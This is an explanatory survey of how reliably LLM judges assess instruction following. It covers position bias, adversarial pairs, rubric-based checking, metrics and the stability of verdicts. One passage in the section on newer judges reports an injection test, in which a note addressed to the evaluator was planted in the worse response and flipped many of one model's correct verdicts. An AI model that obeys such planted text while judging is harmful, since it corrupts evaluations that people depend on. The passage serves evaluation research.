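Researchers often score responses to open-ended requests by showing an LLM judge two responses and asking which is better. Much of this work began with GPT-4 and a prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2023. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) reproduced that prompt in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* and tested how reliable the resulting verdicts were.

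### How a judge compares two responses

The prompt contains the user's question and the two responses, followed by directions to consider each response's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail and give it an overall score from 1 to 10. The judge returns a line with the two scores, then an explanation. The higher score wins, and equal scores are a tie. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used a shorter prompt, to which the judge replies only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)", with no explanation and no ties.

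If a language model gives scores before explaining them, the explanation cannot affect the scores, because the model writes its output from beginning to end. On 80 questions, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human annotators 52.7% of the time when it gave scores first and 56.5% when it explained first. The annotators averaged 71.7% agreement with the majority, but this figure is somewhat inflated because their own votes helped to set that majority.

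To check for order effects, researchers run the judge twice and exchange the two responses the second time. Let $v(a, b)$ be the winning response, or a tie, when the judge reads $a$ first. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{conflict rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[v(a_i, b_i) \neq v(b_i, a_i)\big]$$

Wang, Li and their co-workers ran this test on responses from Vicuna-13B, an open model, paired with responses from ChatGPT or from the weaker Alpaca-13B. The results, in per cent:

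| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3 | 23.8 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5 | 92.5 | 5.0 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5 | 90.0 | 52.5 |

GPT-4 favoured the first response and ChatGPT the second, although the prompt told them to ignore the order. The order changed GPT-4's verdicts mainly when the responses were close in quality. This is common in instruction following, where two responses may differ only in whether they meet one constraint.

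When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, follow a common practice and record a tie. This can produce other contradictions, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 15.2% of small sets of responses contained a contradiction of this kind or a circular preference, and most of the contradictions involved ties. Zeng and colleagues instead average the accuracy over both orders, so a judge that always picks the first response scores 50%.

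### Finding and weighing the constraints

Neither prompt lists the constraints, so the judge has to find them in the user's instruction, check each one in both responses, and decide how much a broken constraint matters compared with clearer or fuller writing. Judges did worse when comparing whole responses than when working from a checklist, and Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the constraints are hard to find.

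Of the earlier responses to the Canberra instruction, response A, "the capital of australia is canberra", meets all four constraints. Response C, "The capital of Australia is Canberra.", breaks the requirements for lower case and no full stop, but looks properly written. A judge that overlooks those two requirements will probably prefer C.

The 2023 template makes this mistake easier to make. None of its four criteria covers obeying the instruction, and "level of detail" rewards a longer response even if the user set a word limit. The template also has no rule for weighing a missed keyword against a better explanation, so two careful judges could prefer different responses without either misreading anything. A single preference doesn't show which constraint, if any, decided it.

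### LLMBar's misleading pairs

Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar to test whether judges can put instruction following ahead of appearance. It has 419 pairs of responses, and only one response in each pair follows the instruction. The 100 natural pairs come from existing collections of human preferences. The researchers edited or discarded pairs in which neither response was objectively better. For example, they dropped a pair in which the responses to a request for a yes-or-no question were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?"

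The other 319 pairs are adversarial, meaning that the worse response is likely to look better. The researchers obtained these responses in four ways:

| Subset | Pairs | Source of the misleading response |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | a stronger model's or a person's answer to a similar instruction |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a variation that GPT-4 wrote |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, told to write something plausible but unhelpful |
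| Manual | 46 | the researchers themselves |

One Neighbor instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The correct response is just "96". The misleading response explains the general formula at length but never applies it, because it originally answered a question about how to calculate the area of any cube.

The researchers then had four judges built on ChatGPT assess each candidate pair in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked and corrected the remaining pairs by hand. This filter selects for ChatGPT's mistakes, which partly explains why ChatGPT scored worse than chance on these pairs. For the same reason, no judge's score on the adversarial pairs estimates how often it errs on ordinary responses.

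Two experts who had not built the benchmark judged a random sample of 80 pairs to test whether the pairs have clear answers. They agreed on 75, or 94%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%, but even the low end is well above the 63% and 66% that Zeng and colleagues cite for two earlier collections of human preferences.

GPT-4 with the plain prompt chose correctly in 93.5% of natural pairs and 73.1% of adversarial ones, where guessing would give 50%. It did worst on the Neighbor pairs, at 64.2%. The researchers then tried several additions to the prompt, with these results in per cent:

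| Prompt for GPT-4 | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs | Same verdict in both orders (adversarial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.5 | 73.1 | 89.0 |
| Rules | 95.5 | 80.8 | 91.0 |
| Rules and reasoning before the verdict | 94.5 | 76.6 | 87.6 |
| Rules and a review of conflicting verdicts | 94.5 | 80.1 | 96.0 |
| Rules and self-written criteria | 93.0 | 82.0 | 88.3 |
| Rules and a self-written response | 95.5 | 82.6 | 88.0 |
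| Rules, criteria and response | 96.0 | 82.8 | 88.2 |

Under the rules, the judge must first consider whether a response carries out the instruction, and only then its helpfulness or detail. A response should also contain neither more nor less than the instruction requires. These few rules account for 7.7 of the 9.7 points gained on adversarial pairs, which suggests that GPT-4 could often identify which response followed the instruction but gave that too little weight.

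The self-written criteria are meant to identify an instruction's constraints. Before it sees any responses, GPT-4 writes up to three questions about what a good one must do. For the instruction "Give three tips for staying healthy", its first question was whether the response provides exactly three tips. In the self-written response method, GPT-4 answers the instruction itself, then uses its answer to guide its comparison of the two responses being judged.

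Asking for reasoning before the verdict lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often favored the polished response even more. Asking for reasoning had produced a small gain in the test with 80 questions, but there the annotators judged general quality and the polished response was not meant to mislead the judge.

The last column of the table shows the limits of swapping the order of the two responses. Plain GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 89.0% of adversarial pairs. It was right in exactly one order for the other 11.0%, which adds 5.5 points to its accuracy. The remaining 67.6 points must come from pairs it got right both times, so it got about 21% of pairs wrong both times. Most of its errors would therefore pass a swap test, as can happen when a judge favors a longer or more polished response regardless of its position.

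LLMBar covers only part of the problem of judging constraints. In many of its published examples, as with the cube, the worse response answers a different request instead of breaking a condition on length or format. In a smaller follow-up, Zeng and colleagues found that instructions combining several constraints on wording were also challenging to judge.

### Judging revisions to long answers

LLMBar's adversarial pairs are unusual by design, but GPT-4 also struggled with responses from ordinary use. For *KIWI*, Xu, Lo and colleagues (2024) showed people with experience in language-processing research a prepared research question and a model's answer, and had them give the model a series of instructions for revising it. The instructions were often precise, such as putting a definition in the first sentence. The users rated each of 1,260 revisions good, neutral or bad. GPT-4 then judged 186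 of the revisions one at a time, predicting whether the user had rated each one good.

GPT-4 was right in 63% of cases. Always choosing the more common label, "not good", would have been right in 53%. The paper's text describes GPT-4's result as slightly worse than that baseline, but its results table gives 63%, which matches the precision and recall listed there.

GPT-4 was also lenient. It rated 75% of the revisions as good, while users had approved only about 47%. It accepted 91% of the revisions users had approved, but also about 60% of those they had not. Giving it ten similar examples with their ratings raised its accuracy to 68% but made it strict instead, and it rejected 41% of the revisions users had approved. A second group of people agreed with the original ratings 80% of the time, though they rated only 65 revisions.

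The most common fault in the failed revisions, found in 31% of them, was a change the user had not asked for. One user wanted at most three sentences on the advantages and disadvantages of each method. The model shortened those paragraphs but also added a new one and dropped earlier information. This kind of fault may help explain the leniency, because a judge that looks for the requested change will find it, but has to compare the whole of the old and new answers to notice the unrequested ones.

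### Newer judges

These results describe GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2024, and the best judges have improved a good deal since. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested newer models on all of LLMBar, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning chose correctly in 91.4% of pairs, and GPT-5.6 in 89.6% with reasoning and 87.8% without. Weighted by the number of pairs in each subset, GPT-4's 2023 scores were 76.5% with the plain prompt and 87.2% with rules, criteria and a response of its own. The prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but careful prompting in 2023 seems to have raised accuracy about as much as several generations of better models did without reasoning.

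Scores above 90% on LLMBar are close to the 94% agreement rate between experts, so there is little room left to separate the strongest judges. Wen and colleagues describe LLMBar as approaching saturation, but they found that ranking several responses from the same model remains hard.

Smaller judges score well below that ceiling. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 74.2% in Subramanian's test, slightly below plain GPT-4 in 2023. *VERA* (2026), a method for training judges, reached 65.0% on the adversarial pairs with an 8-billion-parameter model and 70.2% with a 14-billion-parameter one, both below GPT-4's original 73.1%. Combining judges doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) reports that a majority vote of five judges was wrong on 37% of held-out LLMBar pairs.

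Appearance still influences strong judges. On RM-Bench, another set of response pairs, GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 points of accuracy when the worse response was the more elaborate one. Subramanian also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. One of them, Mercury-Decide, scored 88.5% on LLMBar, as good as GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but it was much easier to sway. When Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator to the worse response, 49.0% of Mercury-Decide's correct verdicts flipped, compared with 0.4% to 2.3% for the Claude and GPT judges.

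### Whether the model or the prompt matters more

LLMBar's first results came from only five models, which is too few to separate the effect of a prompt from the effect of the model that receives it. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *ReIFE*, combined 25 open models with 15 ways of prompting a judge. They tested all 375 combinations on both parts of LLMBar, on MT-Bench's human preferences between chatbot responses, and on a set of summaries written to specific requirements. The ranges of average accuracy, in per cent, were:

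| What varies | All four sets | LLMBar adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Model, averaged over 15 prompts | 50.3 to 84.2 | 36.3 to 81.3 |
| Prompt, averaged over 25 models | 60.8 to 67.9 | 40.8 to 61.8 |

The choice of model matters far more than the prompt over this whole range, but the range includes very small models that did little better than guessing. The five best models differed by only 5.7 points overall, less than the 7.1 points between the best and worst prompts. The prompt mattered about three times as much on the adversarial pairs as it did overall.

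A bad prompt can hurt a strong judge more than a good one can help it. Choosing the best prompt for Llama-3.1-405B separately on each of the four sets improves its score by only 3.2 points on average over a simple baseline prompt. Elaborate methods often did worse than the baseline, which averaged 66.2%. Prompts that staged a debate between several roles averaged about 62%, and one that asked for an aspect-by-aspect comparison in a single reply averaged 60.8%.

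Liu and colleagues also tested the method in which a judge reviews its own conflicting verdicts. It made verdicts much more consistent, raising the average agreement between the two orders from 0.46 to 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. But accuracy rose only from 66.2% to 66.8%.

The prompt hardly affected the models' ranking. Their order under the baseline prompt had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their order averaged over all 15 prompts. Someone choosing a judge can therefore compare candidates with one sensible prompt, provided the test pairs resemble the intended task.

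### Why agreement with people is not enough

The best argument for LLM judges is that they agree with people about general quality at a small fraction of the cost of human judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another on writing and role-play, though less well on mathematics and reasoning. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's own experiments, ten reasoning models were given difficult questions, the correct answers and another model's answers. On average, they judged correctly whether those answers were right 96.5% of the time.

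That figure probably overstates the judges' accuracy somewhat, because the judges set most of the labels. When at least 90% of the 60 judge set-ups agreed, the majority verdict was taken as correct, and people resolved only 47 of the 600 cases. An error shared by nearly all the judges would therefore count as a success. The judges also had a correct answer to compare with, which open-ended instructions don't have.

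Agreement with people's general preferences is an even weaker guide to how well a model judges constraints. In the MT-Bench pairs that Liu and colleagues used, GPT-4o mini matched the human preference 80.2% of the time and GPT-4o 79.8%, close to the 81% rate at which people agreed with one another. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the two models scored 68.3% and 84.5%. In Subramanian's test of newer models, Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 without reasoning were also close on MT-Bench, half a point apart, but were 13.6 points apart on LLMBar.

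A simple calculation shows how a large weakness can stay hidden. Let $q$ be the share of pairs in which the response that follows the instruction better is also the less polished one. If a judge agrees with people on a share $a$ of the other pairs and a share $b$ of these, its overall agreement is

$$(1 - q)\,a + q\,b$$

Suppose $q$ is 5% and $a$ is 85%. A judge then scores 80.75% if it gets every difficult pair wrong and 85.75% if it gets them all right. With 200 pairs, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The human preferences also may not reflect how well a response followed the instruction, because people can choose a more engaging response over one that did what the instruction said.

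Choosing a prompt by its agreement with people can therefore make a judge worse at instruction following. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the comparison prompts from three popular benchmarks as well as the baseline prompt, which they took from Zeng and colleagues:

| Prompt for GPT-4o | MT-Bench preferences | LLMBar adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 79.8 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 83.2 | 78.8 |
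| WildBench | 84.0 | 75.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 83.7 | 70.2 |

The three benchmark prompts each raised the judge's agreement with people by about four points over the baseline, but lowered its accuracy on the adversarial pairs by 5.7 to 14.3 points. A developer who tuned the judge on MT-Bench alone would have chosen WildBench's prompt and lost nine points of accuracy on the pairs where the better-looking response is not the one that follows the instruction.

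## Judges that check one requirement at a time

A judge given a rubric answers a separate yes-or-no question about each constraint, so it doesn't have to find and weigh the constraints itself. Qin and colleagues built InFoBench this way in 2024 and score a model by the share of the benchmark's 2,250 questions that get a yes.

For example, one instruction in MCJudgeBench, which Lee and colleagues assembled partly from InFoBench, is to write two grammatical sentences using real words and no letter "e". A small language model wrote, "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree."

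| Question | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Are there exactly two sentences? | yes |
| Does the text avoid the letter "e"? | no |
| Is it grammatical, with valid words? | yes |

The second sentence contains four e's, so the response meets two of the three constraints. A judge that gave one overall mark could easily rate this response highly because it reads well. Asking about the letter separately makes the failure hard to overlook, although a short program would check for it more reliably than a language model. Rubrics are more useful for requirements such as good grammar, which no simple program can check.

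Later benchmarks apply the same method to different instructions. As Xu and colleagues describe, FollowBench adds constraints to an instruction one level at a time, while ComplexBench combines them in structures such as chains. Goldstein and colleagues list several more, including CF-Bench, which covers 1,000 Chinese prompts and ranks each prompt's requirements by priority. For AdvancedIF, experts wrote an average of 6 to 10 criteria for each of 1,645 prompts, some of which include a conversation or a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model, given before the user writes anything). ComplexConstraints has only 75 public prompts, but each has 10 to 40 criteria.

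Splitting an instruction can create questions that depend on each other. One instruction in MCJudgeBench asks for an age rating for a violent video game and an unemotional explanation of at most 50 characters. The model answered only "R-rated", which was the correct rating but left out the explanation. Three rubrics ask whether there is an explanation, whether it stays within 50 characters and whether it is unemotional. The annotators labelled all three "no", so one omission counts as three broken constraints. A judge that answered "yes" on length, because a missing explanation can't exceed 50 characters, would lose credit for a defensible answer.

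### A judge that always says yes

MCJudgeBench has 141 instructions with 653 constraints. Lee and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to write the responses, because stronger models break too few constraints to test a judge properly. People then labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no", and the judges had to choose among the same three labels. The annotators chose "yes" for 555 constraints, "partial" for 33 and "no" for 65. A judge that ignored the response and always answered "yes" would therefore have a judge accuracy of

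$$\frac{555}{653} = 85.0\%$$

Lee and colleagues tested seven models, four of them both with and without written reasoning, which gives 11 sets of verdicts. Eight of the 11 were less accurate than always answering yes.

Macro-F1 exposes such a judge. It is the average of the F1 scores for the separate labels. For the label "yes", precision is the share of the judge's "yes" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the constraints labelled "yes" that the judge recognises. With three labels,

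$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(F_1^{\text{yes}} + F_1^{\text{partial}} + F_1^{\text{no}}\right)$$

A judge that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 1 on the "yes" label, for an F1 of 0.92. It never answers "partial" or "no", so its F1 on each of those labels is 0, and its macro-F1 is about 0.31.

| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 85.0 | 0.31 |
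| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without reasoning | 85.5 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 85.3 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 84.8 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 80.9 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0 | 0.44 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the best macro-F1, but the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B has higher accuracy. Accuracy is as misleading about judges here as it is about the models they score. Most constraints are met, so a judge can have high accuracy without detecting the failures.

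In this test, the 33 constraints labelled "partial" determine a third of the macro-F1 score, so a few verdicts can change it, and differences of one or two hundredths between judges mean little. Macro-F1 also penalises a judge for answering "partial" instead of "no", even though the difference would not matter in a benchmark that counts both as failures. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) instead reports two figures, the share of correct outputs that pass and the share of flawed outputs that fail.

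### Cases on which judges disagree

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, concentrated on verdicts that are likely to go wrong. They started with 20,685 rubrics that people had written or checked for six earlier benchmarks, and had nine open models respond to the instructions. Four judges (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) then helped to select and label the cases:

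1. The judges answered all the rubrics for a response at once. The researchers dropped every rubric on which the four agreed.
2. The judges answered each remaining rubric separately and gave their reasons. If they now agreed, the case went into the easy set, with their shared verdict as its gold label.
3. If they still disagreed, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the reasons and gave verdicts of their own. If these two agreed, the case went into the hard set. Otherwise the researchers dropped it.

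This left 3,486 verdicts, 2,034 of them easy and 1,452 hard. The main measure is balanced accuracy, which gives met and broken constraints equal weight however many there are of each:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{met constraints judged met}}{\text{all met constraints}} + \frac{\text{broken constraints judged broken}}{\text{all broken constraints}}\right)$$

A judge that always says yes gets 100% on the met constraints and 0% on the broken ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. Random guessing also gives 50%. These are the results for eight judges, in per cent:

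| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| o3-mini | 87.2 | 70.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0 |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8 |

GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks have used as their judge, scored 55.97% on the hard cases, only six points above guessing.

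The way the researchers chose the hard cases explains part of this. When four judges split on a yes-or-no question, at least one and at most three of them are wrong, so their average accuracy on such cases must be between 25% and 75%, however good they are on other questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four, so its low score is little evidence of its general ability. GPT-4o was not, although it may share some weaknesses with GPT-4.1, which comes from the same company. Even the easy cases are ones on which the judges disagreed at first. The two sets together make up only 17% of the original rubrics, so neither column estimates how often a judge errs on an ordinary rubric.

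o3's score of 84.8% has a different problem, because o3 helped set the labels. The benchmark includes a hard case only if o3 agreed with its label after reading the other judges' reasons, so the score partly measures whether o3 reaches the same verdict without those reasons. On disputed cases that people had labelled, o3 matched the human verdict 79.9% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro took no part in the labelling, so its score of 83.0% is better evidence that a strong judge can handle the hard cases.

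People also checked a sample of 160 labels from the finished benchmark and agreed with 85.0% of them. Two annotators can agree often by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this check it was 0.702, which implies a chance rate of about 50%. With a sample of 160, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 79% to 90%. A judge that always agreed with careful people would therefore score only around 85% against these labels, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish o3 and Gemini 3 Pro from a perfect judge.

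### Finding broken constraints and ranking responses

For IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues relied on human verdicts, except where an existing benchmark supplied a checking program. Their dataset has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. All the responses to one instruction come from the same model, so they differ less in style and general quality than responses from different models would. The annotators found that 74.6% of the constraints were met.

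The researchers tested two abilities. A judge had to decide whether each constraint was met, and its verdicts had to put the responses in the right order. New annotators who had not helped to build the benchmark did the same task, which provides a human baseline:

| Judge | F1 on met constraints | F1 on broken constraints | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
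| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 |

High scores on met constraints are weak evidence that a judge is accurate, because a judge that always said yes would score about 0.85, roughly the same as Qwen3-32B. The judges' scores differ far more on broken constraints, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.681. If its precision and recall there were equal, it missed about a third of the broken constraints, and about a third of the failures it reported were not failures.

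Part of the gap between the two F1 columns arises because broken constraints are rarer. A judge that was right on 90% of both kinds would score about 0.93 on met constraints and 0.82 on broken ones, because the larger group of met constraints would add many false alarms to its reports of failure. Comparison with the human baseline accounts for this, since people judged the same mixture. Gemini 3 Pro came within 0.014 of people on met constraints but fell 0.063 short on broken ones. People scored only 0.744 on broken constraints, which shows that these are hard to judge even for careful readers.

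To rank the responses to an instruction, Wen and colleagues sorted them by the share of constraints that the judge called met. They compared this order with human verdicts only on pairs where one response met everything that the other did and at least one constraint more. Nobody had to decide whether breaking a length limit is worse than leaving out a keyword. The measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. If two rankings put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then without ties

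$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

This is 1 for identical rankings, 0 if half of the pairs match and −1 if one ranking reverses the other. Ties are common when scores are shares of a few constraints, so Wen and colleagues used a version called tau-b,

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_1)(C + D + T_2)}}$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of pairs tied only in the first ranking and only in the second. If there were no ties, Gemini 3 Pro's 0.609 would mean that it put about 80% of pairs in the right order, and people's 0.755 would mean about 88%. A judge can do fairly well on single constraints and still rank poorly, because the responses to be ranked often differ in only one or two verdicts.

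IF-RewardBench also tests checklists against comparing whole responses, and the checklist gave a higher average ranking correlation for every general-purpose model tested both ways. For example, the correlation was 0.572 against 0.513 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.395 against 0.288 for DeepSeek-V3.2. But the advantage came from instructions with a system prompt or several turns of conversation. On single-turn instructions, both of these models ranked slightly better by comparing whole responses, with correlations of 0.589 against 0.561 and 0.397 against 0.359. The comparison method may benefit from many more verdicts, since the judge compares each response with up to seven others. People had also corrected each checklist by hand, an advantage that checklists would lack in many practical settings.

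Judging became harder when instructions had more constraints and when stronger models wrote the responses. The second effect is a problem for benchmarks, which are usually used to compare strong models.

### The constraints that judges get wrong most often

Pan and colleagues sorted their rubrics into 13 types and measured plain accuracy on each. The results for six of them, in per cent, show that different judges have different weaknesses:

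| Rubric type | Example of a requirement | GPT-4o | o3-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | list sorted by date, oldest first | 61.3 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
| Format | a travelogue video script | 66.8 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Quantity | at least three clues in each explanation | 68.7 | 88.6 | 86.6 |
| Task completion | replace every instance of a phrase | 66.3 | 72.4 | 86.6 |
| Quality | a clear meaning in each sentence | 72.5 | 75.2 | 83.2 |
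| Persona | a painfully shy 11-year-old girl | 72.0 | 77.6 | 81.6 |
| All 13 types | | 71.2 | 81.4 | 86.2 |

GPT-4o did worst on order. The other two judges are reasoning models, and they did well on order and quantity, presumably because they can count and compare items step by step before answering. They did worse on judging quality and whether a response stayed in character. Pan and colleagues describe format as consistently difficult for all judges, but they compare it only with the related types, order and quantity. o3-mini's accuracy on format was higher than its average over all 13 types.

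Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern on ordinary cases. Their judges did best on numbers and format. They did worst on style and on constraints that require understanding a social situation, where they also fell furthest behind people. Constraints that form a chain or apply only under a condition were harder to judge than single constraints or simple lists.

Judges are therefore most accurate on requirements that a program could often check instead, and least accurate on tone, persona and social context, where the judge's verdict may be the only one available.

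### Credit for partial compliance

Many requirements can be partly met. One of Pan and colleagues' rubrics requires an itinerary to recommend a length of stay for every destination. An itinerary that does so for only four of its five destinations fails this rubric, but a judge may answer "yes" after finding several recommended lengths of stay, without checking the remaining destinations.

The three labels in MCJudgeBench make this error visible. When people had labelled a constraint "partial", most judges were more likely to answer "yes" than "partial". Lee and colleagues report separate F1 scores for representative judges, all of which did best on "yes" and by far the worst on "partial". The prompt had told the judges to use "partial" when there was clear evidence that a response met a requirement only in part, and not to reward fluent writing that broke a requirement.

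Judges also make the opposite mistake, denying full credit for constraints that people considered met. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 77.5% on MCJudgeBench, or about 147 wrong verdicts. Only 98 constraints had a label other than "yes", so even if GPT-5.2 got all of those wrong, it also misjudged at least 49 constraints labeled "yes".

A judge is more lenient when it has to search a long text. Goldstein and colleagues had people label 305 pairs of a requirement and a response, 227 as valid and 78 as invalid. They gave the judge Gemma-4-31B the original prompt, the complete document and one requirement to check. It accepted 292 of the 305 pairs, including 68 of the 78 invalid ones. Its accuracy was still 77%, but a judge that accepted every pair would get 74%. The judge rejected far more of the invalid pairs when the researchers showed it only the relevant passage, so they conclude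 that it had mostly failed to find that passage in the complete document.

### Repeated runs and rearranged prompts

A language model that picks its words partly at random can give different verdicts on the same response. Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times with this randomness switched on and counted the constraints whose verdict changed at least once. They then switched the randomness off and tried two kinds of harmless change. For the prompt, they reordered the constraints, formatted the list differently or moved the sections around. For the response, they used 201 rewritten versions that people had checked to make sure that every label still applied. The share of verdicts that changed, in per cent, was:

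| Judge | Any change in five runs | Rearranged prompt | Rewritten response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning | 2.9 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 14.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 5.2 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 6.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 14.7 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 24.2 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
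| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.4 | 10.5 | 4.5 |

The column for five runs is not directly comparable with the others, because five runs give a verdict more chances to change. Any two runs of GPT-5.2 with reasoning disagreed on 7.4% of constraints, so rearranging the prompt changed its verdicts about as often as rerunning the same prompt. Llama often failed to return its verdicts in the required format when the prompt was rearranged, and counting those failures as changes raises its figure from 10.5% to 27.6%.

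Some of the changes attributed to a new prompt may also be random. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between identical runs, even with settings chosen to remove randomness.

When a new prompt or a rewritten response changed whether a verdict was correct, changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right were usually fairly balanced. Most judges changed their verdicts most often on instructions with only two constraints, so having more constraints did not explain the instability. Lee and colleagues suggest that longer lists of constraints may divide the task into clearer questions.

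A stable judge is not necessarily accurate, since one that always answered yes would be perfectly stable. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning was the most stable judge over five runs, but six other sets of verdicts had a higher macro-F1.

Shergadwala also examined judges' reasons for their verdicts. Four judge set-ups repeatedly assessed texts from two simulated personnel tools, one writing performance reviews and the other career statements. Over 99% of repeated verdicts agreed. Shergadwala then extracted the key evidence from each reason, such as a word count, grouped the reasons with equivalent evidence and measured the share of runs in the largest group. For requirements that involve counting, this share fell to about 19%. A judge might report 155 words on one run and 170 on the next, and pass the text both times because the limit is 200. The verdict is right, but a judge whose counts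 vary this much can't be relied on when the text has 198 words.

Different judges disagree with each other more than one good judge disagrees with itself. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 454 criteria for responses to medical questions, taking each judge's majority verdict over three runs. Agreement between two judges ranged from 84.4% to 90.8%, and all three agreed on 81.5% of the criteria. The experiments used different material, so the comparison is rough. If the remaining 18.5% of criteria have right answers, at least one judge was wrong on each. Rerunning a single judge would not have revealed most of these disagreements.

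### Newer judges and much longer outputs

The most recent large test with human labels covers a harder setting. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built RuVerBench from the work of AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps with the help of tools. It has 1,615 verdicts on research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens, and 843 on complete records of coding sessions, which average about 49,400. A hired team and an internal group labelled everything independently and agreed on 90.4% of the rubrics, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers then settled each disagreement by going back to the evidence. Balanced accuracy, in per cent, was:

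| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| People, average of the two groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best judges did about as well as people. The comparison slightly favours people, because the final labels came from their own verdicts, so an error that both groups made counts as correct. However, the researchers had removed rubrics that were ambiguous or a matter of taste, which are the hardest for judges, and they ran every judge except Llama-3.1-8B with reasoning switched on. The scores therefore show how well strong judges can do on clear questions, and they can't be compared directly with those from RubricEval, which selected its cases for disagreement.

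RuVerBench also shows how much plain accuracy depends on the share of rubrics that are satisfied. Coding agents satisfied 698 of 843 rubrics, so a judge that always output "yes" would be right 82.8% of the time. The research reports satisfied only 631 of 1,615, so the same judge would be right 39.1% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 50% on both sets.

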